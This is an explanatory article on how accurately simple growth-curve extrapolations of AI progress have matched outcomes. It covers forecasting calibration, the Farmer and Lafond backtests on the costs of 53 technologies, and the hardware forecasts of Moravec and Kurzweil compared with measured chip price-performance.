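# How well simple growth-model forecasts of AI progress have matched what happened

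## What a growth-model forecast says and how it is graded

A growth-model forecast fits a curve with a few parameters to the past values of a growing quantity and extends that curve into the future. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Researchers now treat many measures of artificial intelligence the same way, from the computation used to train a model to the revenue of the companies that sell it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review, compares trend extrapolation with expert surveys, prediction markets and models built around computing power. The review lists extrapolation's basis in observed data as a strength and its assumption of continuity as a weakness, because a method that assumes continuity cannot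 predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Extrapolation does produce numbers and dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### The curves

The commonest growth model is the exponential:

y = y₀ · 2^(t/D)

Here y₀ is the starting value, t is the time since the start, and D is the doubling time. A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of change is proportional to its size. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a population where births and deaths both scale with the number of animals. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/D, which is a straight line with slope 1/D. Exponential growth is therefore a straight line on a log scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value instead of adding to it. Anyone can extend that line with a ruler, and a change in the doubling time appears as a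 bend.

A doubling time of seven months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extrapolates that rate to 2030 and forecasts AI roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The arithmetic is correct, since a factor of 5,000 is a little over twelve doublings, which take about 86 months and so end in 2030. But the research organisation METR found that doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, and it isn't clear that a task 5,000 times as long takes 5,000 times the capability.

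A complete growth-model forecast can consist of three numbers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI will be so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI tools. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that the target corresponded to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would give November 2027, and seven months would give early 2029.

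Other curves bend on the log scale. The logistic, or S-curve, bends downward because growth slows as the quantity y nears a ceiling K. Ord writes its rate of change as ky − ky²/K. While y is far below K, the second term is negligible and the curve is almost exactly exponential. Superexponential growth bends upward because its doubling time shrinks. Its most extreme common form is hyperbolic growth, where the rate of change is proportional to y raised to a power above 1 and the curve climbs towards a vertical asymptote, a date at which the formula gives infinity. Ord illustrates it with a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

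Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. The equation is meant to fit only for a while, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption, given the frictions of finite systems. Growth can also fall between exponential and hyperbolic. If a quantity y changes at a rate proportional to y·log y, it grows doubly exponentially, which eventually exceeds every exponential but stays finite at every date.

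These curves look alike early on, which makes forecasting difficult. The table shows four of them, each starting at 1. The exponential doubles every year. The logistic starts at almost the same growth rate but has a ceiling of 100. The doubly exponential curve has 5% more doublings each year than the year before, and the hyperbolic curve takes 5% less time for each doubling than for the one before.

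| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 46 | 49 |
| 8 | 72 | 256 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 91 | 1,024 | 6,100 | 11,700 |

At year three the highest value is about a fifth above the lowest, a gap that modest measurement noise would hide. At year ten it is more than a hundred times the lowest. (The hyperbola reaches its asymptote at year 20.)

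In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a product of two logistic curves to METR's measurements for 15 leading models. One curve represents the underlying language model and the other the step-by-step reasoning that developers added from 2024. Their projection and METR's exponential are similar until about July 2026, after which METR's keeps rising and theirs flattens. They also fitted a single logistic curve, whose squared error on the raw values was far smaller than that of METR's exponential, but they say this comparison is unfair. They had chosen their curve to minimise that error, while METR had fitted the logarithms, so that a miss by a factor of two counts the same at one minute as at ten hours.

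### The quantities

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest of these quantities to treat as an exponential. Sarma and colleagues report that it has grown fourfold to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010, doubling roughly every five to six months. Effective compute multiplies training compute by the gain from better algorithms. For example, if developers use four times as many operations and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective, effective compute grows twelvefold. Nobody can measure the algorithmic gain directly, so its growth rate is much less certain.

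A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, usually scored as a percentage. An exponential therefore can't describe the scores for long, and a logistic curve is the natural choice. Once models solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates strong models from each other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that benchmarks tend to become saturated within one to three years.

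Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, to get around saturation. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Only differences between models' ECI values are meaningful, so the growth model is a straight line in points per year, with no doubling time. Epoch AI estimated the slope at 14 points a year for the best models after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

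METR's time horizon measures an AI's ability by the length of tasks it can complete. METR records how long skilled humans take on each task and models the AI's chance of success as σ(β·(log h − log t)), where t is the human time, h is the AI's time horizon, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so an AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of one-hour tasks and a larger share of shorter ones. Task length has no ceiling, so an exponential could in principle keep fitting the growth in time horizons.

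Revenue can be measured without testing the models, but it depends on prices and customers as well as on what the models can do. Forecasters usually annualise it, scaling the current rate up to a full year.

### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is how close the central guess came to the outcome. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made many such guesses, which the group checked in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The scenario predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, but the best actual score was 74.5%. For quantities that grow exponentially, the ratio of forecast to outcome is more useful than the difference. If a quantity doubles every seven months, a forecast of four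 hours against an outcome of eight is one doubling too low, or seven months behind.

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often things happen, so about 80% of the things they call 80% likely happen. A single number with no stated uncertainty can be graded for accuracy but not for calibration. If the SWE-bench forecast, which missed by 10.5 points, had included an 80% interval from 70% to 92%, the outcome would have fallen inside it. An 80% interval from 82% to 88% would have missed the outcome, even though the central guess and its error would have been the same.

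Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. If a forecaster gives ten 80% intervals and only four contain the outcome, the intervals were probably too narrow. Coverage is less reliable in small samples, since even a calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 80% intervals has about a 12% chance that six or fewer will contain the outcome. Coverage also doesn't account for width, so an interval from zero to infinity would count as a success despite being useless as a forecast.

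Published intervals in AI forecasting are often too narrow because the interval around a fitted doubling time usually covers only the scatter of the points around the curve, on the assumption that the curve has the right shape. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, warns against reading such an interval as if it also covered changes in the test, in how people run it and in who supplies the data.

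The usual grade for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. If a forecaster gives 90% and 70% to two events that happen and 60% to one that does not, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, and the score is their average, about 0.15. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying so, and 0.25 from exaggerating to 90%.

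A simple hit rate lacks this property. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own predictions and counted 33 (48%) as full hits. That rate would be excellent if each prediction had been given a 50% chance of coming true, but poor if each had been given 90%.

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario with a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the predicted speed. A value of 1 means progress is on schedule. If a quantity was forecast to rise eightfold in a year (three doublings) but rose fourfold (two doublings), the multiplier is two thirds. This puts errors in dollars, percentage points and hours on one scale. The multiplier measures only accuracy, and errors in the starting value also affect it. For example, the project scored its prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research as behind pace mainly because it had since lowered its estimate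 of the initial speed-up.

### Backtests and live forecasts

A live forecast is published before the outcome is known. Checking one takes years, so analysts also run backtests, or hindcasts. They choose a past date, fit the curve only to data available by then, and score its predictions of what came after. Both are stricter tests than a good fit to known data, because extra parameters nearly always improve that fit, whether or not they help with new data. METR had only a good fit to known data as evidence, as did Ge and colleagues by their own account.

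A backtest can still make a model look better than it is, because the person who runs it knows how things turned out. Suppose an analyst tries twenty combinations of curve, starting year and measure. None has any predictive power, but each has an independent one-in-ten chance of landing near the outcome by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the analyst publishes only the best match, the backtest will look like a success even though every fit used only data from before the cutoff date.

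The selection can be unintentional. METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, with values going back to 2019. A backtest that "predicts" horizons from 2022 therefore uses a measure that no forecaster had then. The measure also became popular partly because its trend was so smooth. ECI values have a similar problem because Epoch AI re-estimates the index as new results come in.

Costa's remedy is to fix the backtest protocol in advance and score the forecasts by interval coverage or by a rule that rewards honest probabilities, such as the Brier score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares candidate curves by how well each predicts data withheld from the fit. This removes the automatic advantage of flexible curves, but people who have seen the whole record still choose the candidates. Live forecasts avoid this problem if someone keeps a record of all of them, not just the ones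 that came true. Even then, Sarma and colleagues point out that good calibration on short-range, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-range ones.

### Twenty forecasts, one test

Suppose twenty forecasters each extrapolate a different measure of AI and give an 80% interval. There is a 20% chance that the whole field speeds up. If it does, all twenty outcomes land above their intervals; otherwise, all twenty land inside. Every forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the share of outcomes inside the intervals will be either 100% or 0%. Counting the results as twenty independent tests would overstate the evidence, because they all depend on whether the field speeds up.

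Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. A forecaster who extended the earlier trends would have guessed too low on both. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that three of his formal forecasts fell inside his intervals and that the two misses were both much too slow. He says a big reason, especially for his earlier forecasts, was that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, and he often settled halfway between the two rates. Misses that share a cause like this are closer to one error than to several.

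If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, then by the standard formula n outcomes give as precise an estimate of the average as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.9 independent forecasts, and eighty more would raise that only to 2.0. At a correlation of 0.2, twenty are equivalent to about four.

Measurements can depend on each other too. Of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's audit of the public record, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, so any flaw in METR's tasks would affect most of the data. Sixteen sources contributed to the record, but by a standard index of concentration it is equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented sources. Forecasters also share evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all moved to expecting fully automated AI research in 2027 after a single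 METR estimate of one company's rate of progress, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond that estimate.

Grouping forecasts by what drives them before averaging helps keep one driver from dominating the result. Seven of the 15 individual predictions that the AI Futures Project graded concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 gave a pace multiplier of 0.75, while averaging by category first gave about 0.65. The project preferred the lower figure because it did not want computing power to dominate. Grouping does not add evidence, however. New evidence would have to come from testing a growth model on other periods, or on technologies that the arrival of reasoning models could not have affected.

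## Backtests on the costs of 53 technologies, and how growth-rate errors compound

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran the most thorough backtest of a simple growth model, using decades of price records for technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. They began with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Milk became about 2% cheaper each year, solar panels 10%, transistors 39% and DNA sequencing 57%. Thirty-nine of the 53 are chemicals or metals, and only four are electronic hardware.

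### The model and the hindcasts

The growth model is a random walk with drift, meaning an exponential decline in cost with noise that accumulates. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock that shifts the whole future path. If a shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive one year, a random walk with the same drift puts their cost 10% higher in every later year too, whereas a straight line fitted on a log scale predicts a return to the old trend. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short range.

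For each forecast, Farmer and Lafond took the latest six annual costs at some past date and averaged the five yearly changes between them. They used this average as the estimated drift and extended it over every later year in the record. Repeating this from every possible starting year produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead. These forecasts are far from independent because they overlap in time. Long records also yield many more forecasts than short ones, and American milk alone accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively. To account for the overlaps, they simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same technologies and record lengths, and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

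### Why the error has two parts

Let y be the logarithm of today's cost, μ the true drift, and μ̂ the drift estimated from m yearly changes. The shocks are independent and have standard deviation K. After τ years the actual log cost is

y + μτ + (the sum of τ future shocks)

and the forecast is y + μ̂τ. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves

error = (μ − μ̂)τ + (the sum of τ future shocks)

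The variances of independent shocks add up, so the sum has variance K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so these two variances also add:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts of the bracket are equal when the forecast looks as many years ahead as the record covers. With five yearly changes in the record, the bracket is 1.2 at one year ahead, 10 at five years and 100 at twenty years. The error in the estimated drift accounts for 80 of that 100. With twenty yearly changes, the bracket at twenty years ahead would be 40.

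Prediction intervals for time series generally cover only random shocks. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* lists three other sources of uncertainty: the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the past data will continue. For a model fitted to five yearly changes, an 80% interval that covers only the shocks would contain about 64% of outcomes at five years and 43% at twenty, even if the model were exactly right. Models usually aren't exactly right, and Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) notes that forecasts often turn out less accurate than the fit to past data would suggest.

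### Predicted and actual errors

The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could explain the gap by autocorrelation, in which part of one year's shock carries over into the next. In their extended model, the shock in year t is v_t + θ·v_(t−1), where the v's are independent and θ sets the size of the carry-over. Good and bad years tend to cancel out less when θ is positive than when they are independent, so the sum of future shocks varies more and the average of past changes is less reliable. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple approximation for long records and distant forecasts, in which autocorrelation multiplies the whole error variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). At θ = 0.63, the value that matched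 the backtest, the factor is 1.9 and the typical error is 38% larger. An 80% interval that ignored the carry-over would contain only about 65% of outcomes.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it reproduced the forecast errors, so they tuned one parameter to the same errors by which they judged the model. Averaging the values estimated from individual technologies gave only 0.25, which their test rejected. But the factor in the approximation can never exceed 2, so no choice of θ could have made the model fit if its squared errors had been five times larger than predicted. The single value also worked for forecasts from one to about twenty years ahead.

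The shape of the error distribution also matched the model's prediction. Depending on the measure, between 16% and 21% of datasets simulated from the model with θ = 0.63 deviated more from the predicted distribution than the real data did. The real errors were therefore consistent with that model, and intervals built from it would have been close to calibrated. At long range, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, but the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

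As the record length m rose from 4 to 16, the forecast errors shrank about as much as they would if each technology's growth rate were constant. If the rates had kept changing, older data would have made the forecasts worse, so most of these technologies probably improved at a fairly steady rate.

I would put more weight on a problem with the sample.

Farmer and Lafond picked the 53 technologies by looking at the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The 13 they dropped include petrol, whose cost hardly changed, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. The backtest therefore measures the typical forecast error for a technology that keeps improving, and mostly leaves out the chance that improvement stops.

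### Other growth laws, and experts

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had earlier compared six growth laws on 62 technologies. One was Moore's law, generalised to any cost that falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. The rest used annual production, a one-year lag or a combination of factors. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on later data, which is typical of overfitting, so the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The variation between technologies was about ten times as large as the differences between the laws.

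Wright's law also had the advantage of using actual production figures for the years being forecast, which real forecasters don't have. It predicts cost from cumulative production, so forecasting the cost in a given year requires forecasting production as well.

Lafond and colleagues explain why Moore's law and Wright's law nearly tied. Production of most technologies grows roughly exponentially, and cumulative production grows even more smoothly because adding up the years evens out fluctuations. Under Wright's law, log cost changes by ω for each unit increase in the logarithm of cumulative production. If that logarithm rises by r a year, log cost changes by ωr a year, as in Moore's law. In their hindcasts on 51 technologies, forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. AI forecasters face the same ambiguity because training compute has grown at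 a fairly steady rate since 2010. A trend in capability over time and a trend over compute can fit the past about equally well, but they would give different forecasts if compute growth slowed.

Experts did worse than either law in a test on energy costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from four methods based on Wright's or Moore's law. The forecasts started at most ten years before 2019, and the researchers checked them against actual costs in that year. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

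Both methods were too pessimistic for five of the six technologies. Their median forecasts were higher than the actual costs, which had fallen faster than the past rate implied. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policy and social and market forces changed the structure of the whole energy sector. If so, the five misses are not independent. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the research centre CMCC, also reports the researchers' caution that six technologies are too few to show that models beat experts in general.

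Experts may do better when they judge what type of technology they are assessing. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate a technology's design complexity and need for customisation. The researchers then used data on past technologies of the same type to convert the ratings into a range of learning rates. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs.

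### Errors in level and errors in date

Forecasters can use an exponential to predict how large a quantity will be at a given date or when it will reach a given level. An error in the growth rate affects the predicted size far more than the predicted date.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the doubling time D at seven months. The true value might be 6.3 months (10% shorter) or four months, which is close to some of METR's later estimates for its time horizon. The table shows the growth under each doubling time and the factor by which the seven-month forecast would be too low.

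| Years ahead | Growth, 7 months | Growth, 6.3 months | Growth, 4 months | Error if truth is 6.3 | Error if truth is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 8 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 11 | 14 | 64 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 380 | 740 | 33,000 | 1.9 | 86 |
| 10 | 140,000 | 540,000 | 1.1 billion | 3.7 | 7,400 |

The error in the number of doublings grows in proportion to the forecast horizon, so the error in the level grows exponentially. The τ² term in the variance formula describes the same effect on the log scale.

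To forecast a date, the forecaster solves the exponential equation for time. With a doubling time of D months, growth from y₀ to a target L takes D·log₂(L/y₀) months. Going from one-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, takes 7.4 doublings, which is 52 months at a doubling time of seven months, 47 at 6.3 and 30 at four. Because this time is proportional to the doubling time, using seven months instead of four moves the date by 22 months, while it changes the forecast level after five years by a factor of 86.

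The target may also be wrong. If the important threshold is 1,670 hours instead of 167, reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings. That adds 23 months if the doubling time is seven months, 13 months if it is four, and 80 months if it is two years, as in Moore's law. Fast growth therefore makes the forecast date less sensitive to a vague target. An error in the growth rate changes the time needed for every remaining doubling. Biological Anchors, a 2020 forecast of when AI training would use enough computation for transformative AI, made such an error.

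Random shocks also make forecast dates uncertain. Dividing the error in log level by the yearly drift gives a rough error in years. Farmer and Lafond forecast solar panel prices from 2013 to 2030 using 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. Their formula, when it accounts for autocorrelation, gives the 2030 price a standard deviation of about 1.0 on the log scale, a factor of 2.8. That equals about ten years of progress if prices fall 10% a year. They put the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%.

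### Applying the results to AI

Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies follow the same kinds of curve as other technologies and improve faster, which is some reason to expect the backtest results to apply to AI. But AI measures grow faster than anything in the backtest. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies, halved in cost about every ten months, while METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months.

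Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line in which K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement on the log scale. Extending that line to a seven-month doubling time gives a K of 0.92. With six yearly changes on record, a five-year forecast would then have a standard deviation equal to a factor of 16 in either direction, or 36 with θ at 0.63. Those factors equal 28 and 36 months of progress, on a forecast of 60 months. This calculation is rough because it extends the line beyond its data, and AI may be less noisy than the line predicts. Transistor costs were less noisy, with a K of 0.24 compared with a predicted 0.40.

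More frequent measurements would not make the growth rate much more certain. In a random walk, the estimated drift is the last log value minus the first, divided by the length of the record, so the values in between don't affect it. Testing a new model every month instead of every year improves the estimate of K but not of the growth rate. An ordinary regression on METR's 15 leading models treats each model's distance from the line as independent of the others. If the shocks accumulate, the regression's interval for the doubling time is too narrow.

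Another difference is that the backtest tested forecasts of unit costs, while training compute and AI revenue are more like production. Farmer and Lafond suspect that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential. They point out that a 1980 forecast of nuclear power based on production alone would have been far more optimistic than a later one.

Breaks in the growth rate are even harder to handle, because the model assumes constant drift. Several of the 53 technologies had breaks, which enlarged the measured errors, but pooling many technologies averages out breaks that happen at different times. AI is a single field, and Epoch AI dates accelerations in two of its main measures to 2024. Farmer and Lafond note that if the drift varies, squared errors can grow faster than τ². For example, if the drift takes a random step with standard deviation s each year,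 the error variance gains a term of about s²τ³/3. They did not need such a term for their cost data.

When a trend breaks, a forecaster has to decide how much of the earlier data to keep. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, found a break around 2010 and based its central projection on the 13.3% annual growth in payload since then. It used a 30-year window for a more conservative scenario and a 10-year window for a more optimistic one.

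If an AI forecaster has six yearly changes and uses only the last two, the bracketed term in the variance formula for a five-year forecast rises from 9.2 to 17.5, and the typical error grows by 38%. Keeping the old growth rate can produce a much larger error. If the doubling time has permanently shortened from seven months to four, a five-year forecast at the old rate is too low by a factor of 86. If the faster growth is temporary and the old rate returns at once, a forecast at the new rate is too high by the same factor. Using a growth rate halfway between the two, as Todd often did in early 2025, makes the forecast wrong by a factor of about nine in either case.

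## Old extrapolations of computing power: Moravec, Kurzweil and the 2018 compute trend

More than twenty years ago, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made growth-model forecasts of AI by extrapolating how much computation a dollar buys. Each estimated the human brain's computing power and predicted when cheap hardware would reach it. Each forecast contains two claims. The first is that computation per dollar will grow at the predicted rate, which price records can settle. The second is that a machine with as much computing power as the brain can match a person, which needs separate evidence.

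### Moravec's forecasts

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec described a thousandfold gain in computation per dollar every twenty years, or a doubling about every two years. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match that by 2030.

Ten years later, Moravec raised his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he started from the retina, which makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation per unit of volume as the retina does. In *When will computer hardware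 match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s.

Grace (2015) read from Moravec's chart that $1,000 would buy 2.3 trillion instructions per second in 2015. Reaching 10¹⁴ by 2025 would then take 5.4 doublings, or one about every 22 months. Grace's own estimate of hardware prices in 2015 was three times as high as the chart implied, which put hardware about three years behind Moravec's curve.

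By 2009 Moravec was less optimistic and expected the gap to close in another 20 to 30 years. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* attributes this to his belief that costs had fallen more slowly since 1990, and adds that AI Impacts knew of no evidence for this slowdown.

### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was higher than Moravec's, and he expected computers to improve faster. Edge's *The Singularity* gives his figure for the brain as 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which is 200 per second for each of the hundred trillion connections he assumed were all working at once. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that about $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2020. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, used 10¹⁶ calculations per second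 and gave a date of about 2023.

Kurzweil's growth model was superexponential. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he wrote of "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth". In the 2005 appendix, the price of 10¹⁶ calculations per second falls from $1,000 in 2023 to one cent in 2037, so computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 100,000 in 14 years, doubling every ten months. He gave audiences a simpler version, quoted in Fortune, in which information technologies double in power every year and so improve a thousandfold in ten.

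Kurzweil's forecasts of how much computing power $1,000 would buy were inconsistent. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he calculated 2045 as the date of the "singularity", and finds that in this calculation $1,000 does not buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second until the early 2030s. Yearly doubling from 2023 would reach that level by about 2026.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

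Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 2.3. The estimate uses the chips sold in each quarter, weighted by how much buyers spent on them. Growth was uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly a doubling per year after that, so three years of data give only a rough estimate of the rate. But a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, which is 5.2 doublings in nine years.

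Chips run faster when they use fewer bits for each number, and neural networks tolerate low precision well. Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits. At the end of 2025 a dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² of these "bit-operations" per second. Dividing by the width of the number format gives the approximate speed that $1,000 bought:

| Number format | Operations per second for $1,000 | Against Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Against Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ |
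|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ | 12% short | 114 times too low |
| 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | reached | 57 times too low |
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | reached | 29 times too low |

Moravec's 1998 forecast was about right. His 1988 forecast was too cautious, since by early 2023, seven years before his date, $1,000 already bought more than three times the 10¹³ operations per second he had forecast, in 16-bit arithmetic. The assessment of the 1998 forecast depends somewhat on how price and speed are measured, because Epoch AI's prices cover the chip without the server around it and its speeds are theoretical peaks. If the server doubled the cost and programs achieved a third of peak speed, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ operations per second in about 2029 with 8-bit numbers and just after 2030 with 16-bit ones.

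Kurzweil's date was too early whatever numerical precision is used to count calculations. Even if every single-bit operation counted as a calculation, $1,000 at the end of 2025 would have bought a seventh of what he forecast for 2023. If Epoch AI's trend continues, $1,000 will buy the amount he forecast between 2034 and 2038, depending on the number format. Adjusting for inflation narrows the gap by less than one doubling, because $1,000 in 2005 was worth about $1,650 in 2025.

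The hundredfold gap between the two brain estimates accounts for much of the difference in dates. If Moravec had used 10¹⁶ with his own growth rate, he would have forecast about 2037, the date the measured trend now implies. If Kurzweil had used 10¹⁴ with yearly doubling, he would have forecast about 2016, which was still far too early because his growth rate was wrong.

The type of hardware matters as much as the precision. In mid-2025 Google's TPU v6e delivered about 18 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H20, a gap equal to seven years of average progress. Part of the gap exists because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit.

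Older measurements mostly show slower growth. Epoch AI had earlier found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for graphics chips typically used in machine-learning research and every 2.95 years for the top graphics chips at any given time. Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022) noted that Nvidia's A100 of 2020 offered only 5% more 32-bit operations per dollar than the V100 of 2017, although lower precision let Nvidia's newest chips train models two to three times faster. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the 32-bit standard and warns that real AI performance may be higher than its chart shows. Judging Moravec on 32-bit figures alone would therefore be too harsh.

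### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) tracked a different input, the computation used to train a single model. This grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI calculated the number of operations from a model's architecture where it could. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity it assumed was in use, usually a third. It aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true figure.

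OpenAI gave no forecast for a particular date. It thought the trend could continue for "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough, but said past trends could not show how long. Many readers extended the line anyway. By OpenAI's figures, training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, and the table extends the trend from there, doubling every 3.4 months. The first three training runs are from Epoch AI's table of models. The last, nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is a New York Times figure reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

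| Date | Extended line | Largest known run | Overshoot in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 9 × 10²⁵ | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.5 |
| March 2023 | 8 × 10²⁸ | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 |
| July 2025 | 2 × 10³¹ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 |
| December 2026 | 8 × 10³² | GPT-6 Astra, about 10²⁷ | 5.9 |

Companies don't disclose every run, but an undisclosed run several hundred thousand times as large as GPT-6 Astra's is not a serious possibility.

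Some of the overshoot comes from starting the line at an exceptionally large training run. Lohn and Musser drew the 3.4-month doubling line lower, so that it passes through 20,000 petaflop/s-days (1.7 × 10²⁴ operations) when GPT-3 appeared. Their line reaches about 1.5 × 10³¹ operations in December 2026, still 4.2 orders of magnitude too high.

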